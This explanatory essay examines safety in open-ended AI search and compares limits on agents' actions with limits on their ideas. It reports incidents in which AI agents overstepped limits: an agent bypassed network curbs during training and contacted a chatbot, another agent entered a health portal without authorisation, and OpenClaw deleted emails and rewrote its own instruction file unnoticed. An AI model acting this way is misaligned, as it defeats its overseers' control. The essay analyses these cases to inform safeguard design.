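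In ordinary machine learning, the ideal objective and the explicit incentives are close: someone who wants a program to label photographs correctly rewards correct labels. In open-ended search, the incentives are more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, so the researcher's role is closer to writing the rules of an economy than to designing a product. For example, a researcher hoping for a helpful general intelligence might reward digital creatures for surviving and reproducing, because those pressures once produced general intelligence on Earth.

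Ecoffet and colleagues examine biological evolution as if it had been an attempt to produce beneficial intelligence. Its only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which used to promote reproduction. But people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

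They regard this departure as largely good. A species that only maximised its number of descendants would not need most art, justice, friendship or philosophy, so much of what people value came from going beyond what evolution rewarded. They conclude that it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that made them. Open-ended search therefore conflicts with the usual aim in AI safety of keeping a system's goals fixed to its designer's.

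The example is true but should give a designer little reassurance. People approve of where humanity ended up because they judge it by human values, which the departure itself produced. An AI that outgrew its incentives might defend its own values just as sincerely, and those values might do nothing for people. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a highly capable agent could have a worthless goal. They note that agents might be more likely to arrive at human moral judgments if moral rules are objective truths, but philosophers disagree about whether they are.

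Their evidence on control is also mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, so people can reshape what an open-ended process has already produced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. Designers could learn more by running an artificial search for a while, making several copies, and letting each continue with different random choices. If the copies produced similar things, designers would have some reason to think they could predict the next run.

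The dilemma about dangerous actions is worse here, because a search may have to run a candidate to learn what it does. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever running one that crashes a robot into a wall. This standard is hard to meet in a long search. Suppose that a search considers a million candidates, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones still misses one on average, and there is a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a filter that catches 99.99 per cent. If that filter also rejects 5 per cent of harmless candidates, the search loses about 50,000 of them, possibly including the behaviour it was meant to find.

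Some limits restrict exploration little because they make the search more useful. Hughes and colleagues point out that an undirected system could spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins, so being able to steer it and understand what it produces matters for usefulness as well as safety. They treat both as minimum requirements for any open-ended system worth building, though they admit that nobody knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They worry most about systems that act on their discoveries immediately, before people can examine them.

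Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are more pessimistic about the tradeoff. They argue that safety, speed and novelty form an impossible triangle, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is the AI agent OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library.

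That shows that safety work lagged behind growth, but not that the lag was unavoidable. A carelessly built system can be slow, dull and dangerous at once, and a better design then improves all three. The triangle applies only to a system that is already as good as anyone can make it. Sheth and colleagues argue for the trade-off without measuring it, and their practical advice is milder than the word "impossible" suggests. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics, and they object to unrestricted use where failures could be severe or irreversible, not to creativity itself.

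Their better argument is that a safety check covers what a system produces today, but an open-ended system will later produce something different. In their formulation, one product can fall below an acceptable level of risk while a later one exceeds it. But that formulation bases both estimates on what the observer knows today, so she could foresee the later danger and refuse to continue. A risk she can recognise only after learning something new is worse, and the only remedy is to keep checking.

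In two reported incidents, limits on the agent OpenClaw were stored where its own activity could remove them. In the first, a user had told OpenClaw to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the contents and dropped the instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In the second, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks.

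### The training pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed an external limit on its internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Its search task was to identify a person from clues and a blog post, and it was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions, sent a trial question to check that the route worked, and then asked a public chatbot 18 questions.

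Monitoring software raised an alarm about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. Its monitoring had underrated some of them, partly because reviewers took an agent's failure to get an answer as a sign that it hadn't reached anything outside.

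OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system with further attacks. The company added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should prevent a repeat, restricted the outside connections it allows, and began improving its detection of unusual traffic. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment measures and testing. According to its 31 August post, Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

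According to Business Standard, OpenAI said its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but the agent did it anyway. A penalty makes an action less likely over the course of training, while a working block makes it impossible from the start. If each of the two new layers missed 1 attempt in 100, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same attempt only once in 10,000. The benefit would be much smaller if a single oversight could defeat both.

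The pause also shows why the drawbacks of limits need to be compared with the drawbacks of not having them. A tighter network block would have taken some engineers' time and perhaps made a few search tasks harder. Without it, OpenAI had to stop much more work than the run that went wrong.

### Limits on action and limits on ideas

Sheth and colleagues reason that an open-ended system must be unpredictable, so people can't foresee whether its products will be harmful. But people can know a lot about what a system will do without being able to predict its exact actions. AlphaGo's moves astonished experts, but the program could only make legal ones. Likewise, an agent with no connection to a company's payroll can't alter it, however surprising the agent's ideas are.

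This works as long as the harm comes from what the agent does, but an idea can also be harmful in itself. Hughes and colleagues worry about discoveries with both good and bad uses, and a recipe for a poison is dangerous even if the agent that wrote it never left its sandbox. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society where scientists study what they like and share everything, and another where a central agency controls what they study and tell each other. The open society might publish the design of a weapon, while the controlled one might discover very little. Blocking network access can't resolve that conflict, so someone has to decide which subjects the system may work on or who may read the results. Those limits do restrict the exploration of ideas.

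For most subjects, limits on what an agent may do restrict which ideas it can test more than which ideas it can have. Suppose a research agent has 100 equally promising hypotheses, exactly one of which is right. It can test 80 within its authorised scope, 15 more if a person approves, and 5 only by doing something nobody will allow. It can still think about all 100, but 15 of the tests are delayed, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it misses the answer because the right hypothesis is one it cannot test. That loss could be serious if the forbidden test was for a cure, and the people giving permission may not see what is at stake. A better way to request permission would recover some of the loss, as would a less risky test that answers the same question.

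Another incident at OpenAI began with an ordinary question. Mediafax reports that on 18 June an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal and opened both public and private files. The Australian authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. The subject was not off limits, and a human researcher could have asked the department for the figures. Staying within the limit would have delayed the agent's answer or, at worst, left it incomplete.

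How a designer imposes a limit may matter as much as where she puts it. A penalty in training changes the same network that produces the agent's ideas, so an agent punished for forbidden actions might also become timid about permitted ones. Blocking an outside connection leaves that network unchanged. It can even allow more exploration, because a developer who trusts the block can let the agent try almost anything within it, though she loses that freedom when the block turns out to have a gap.
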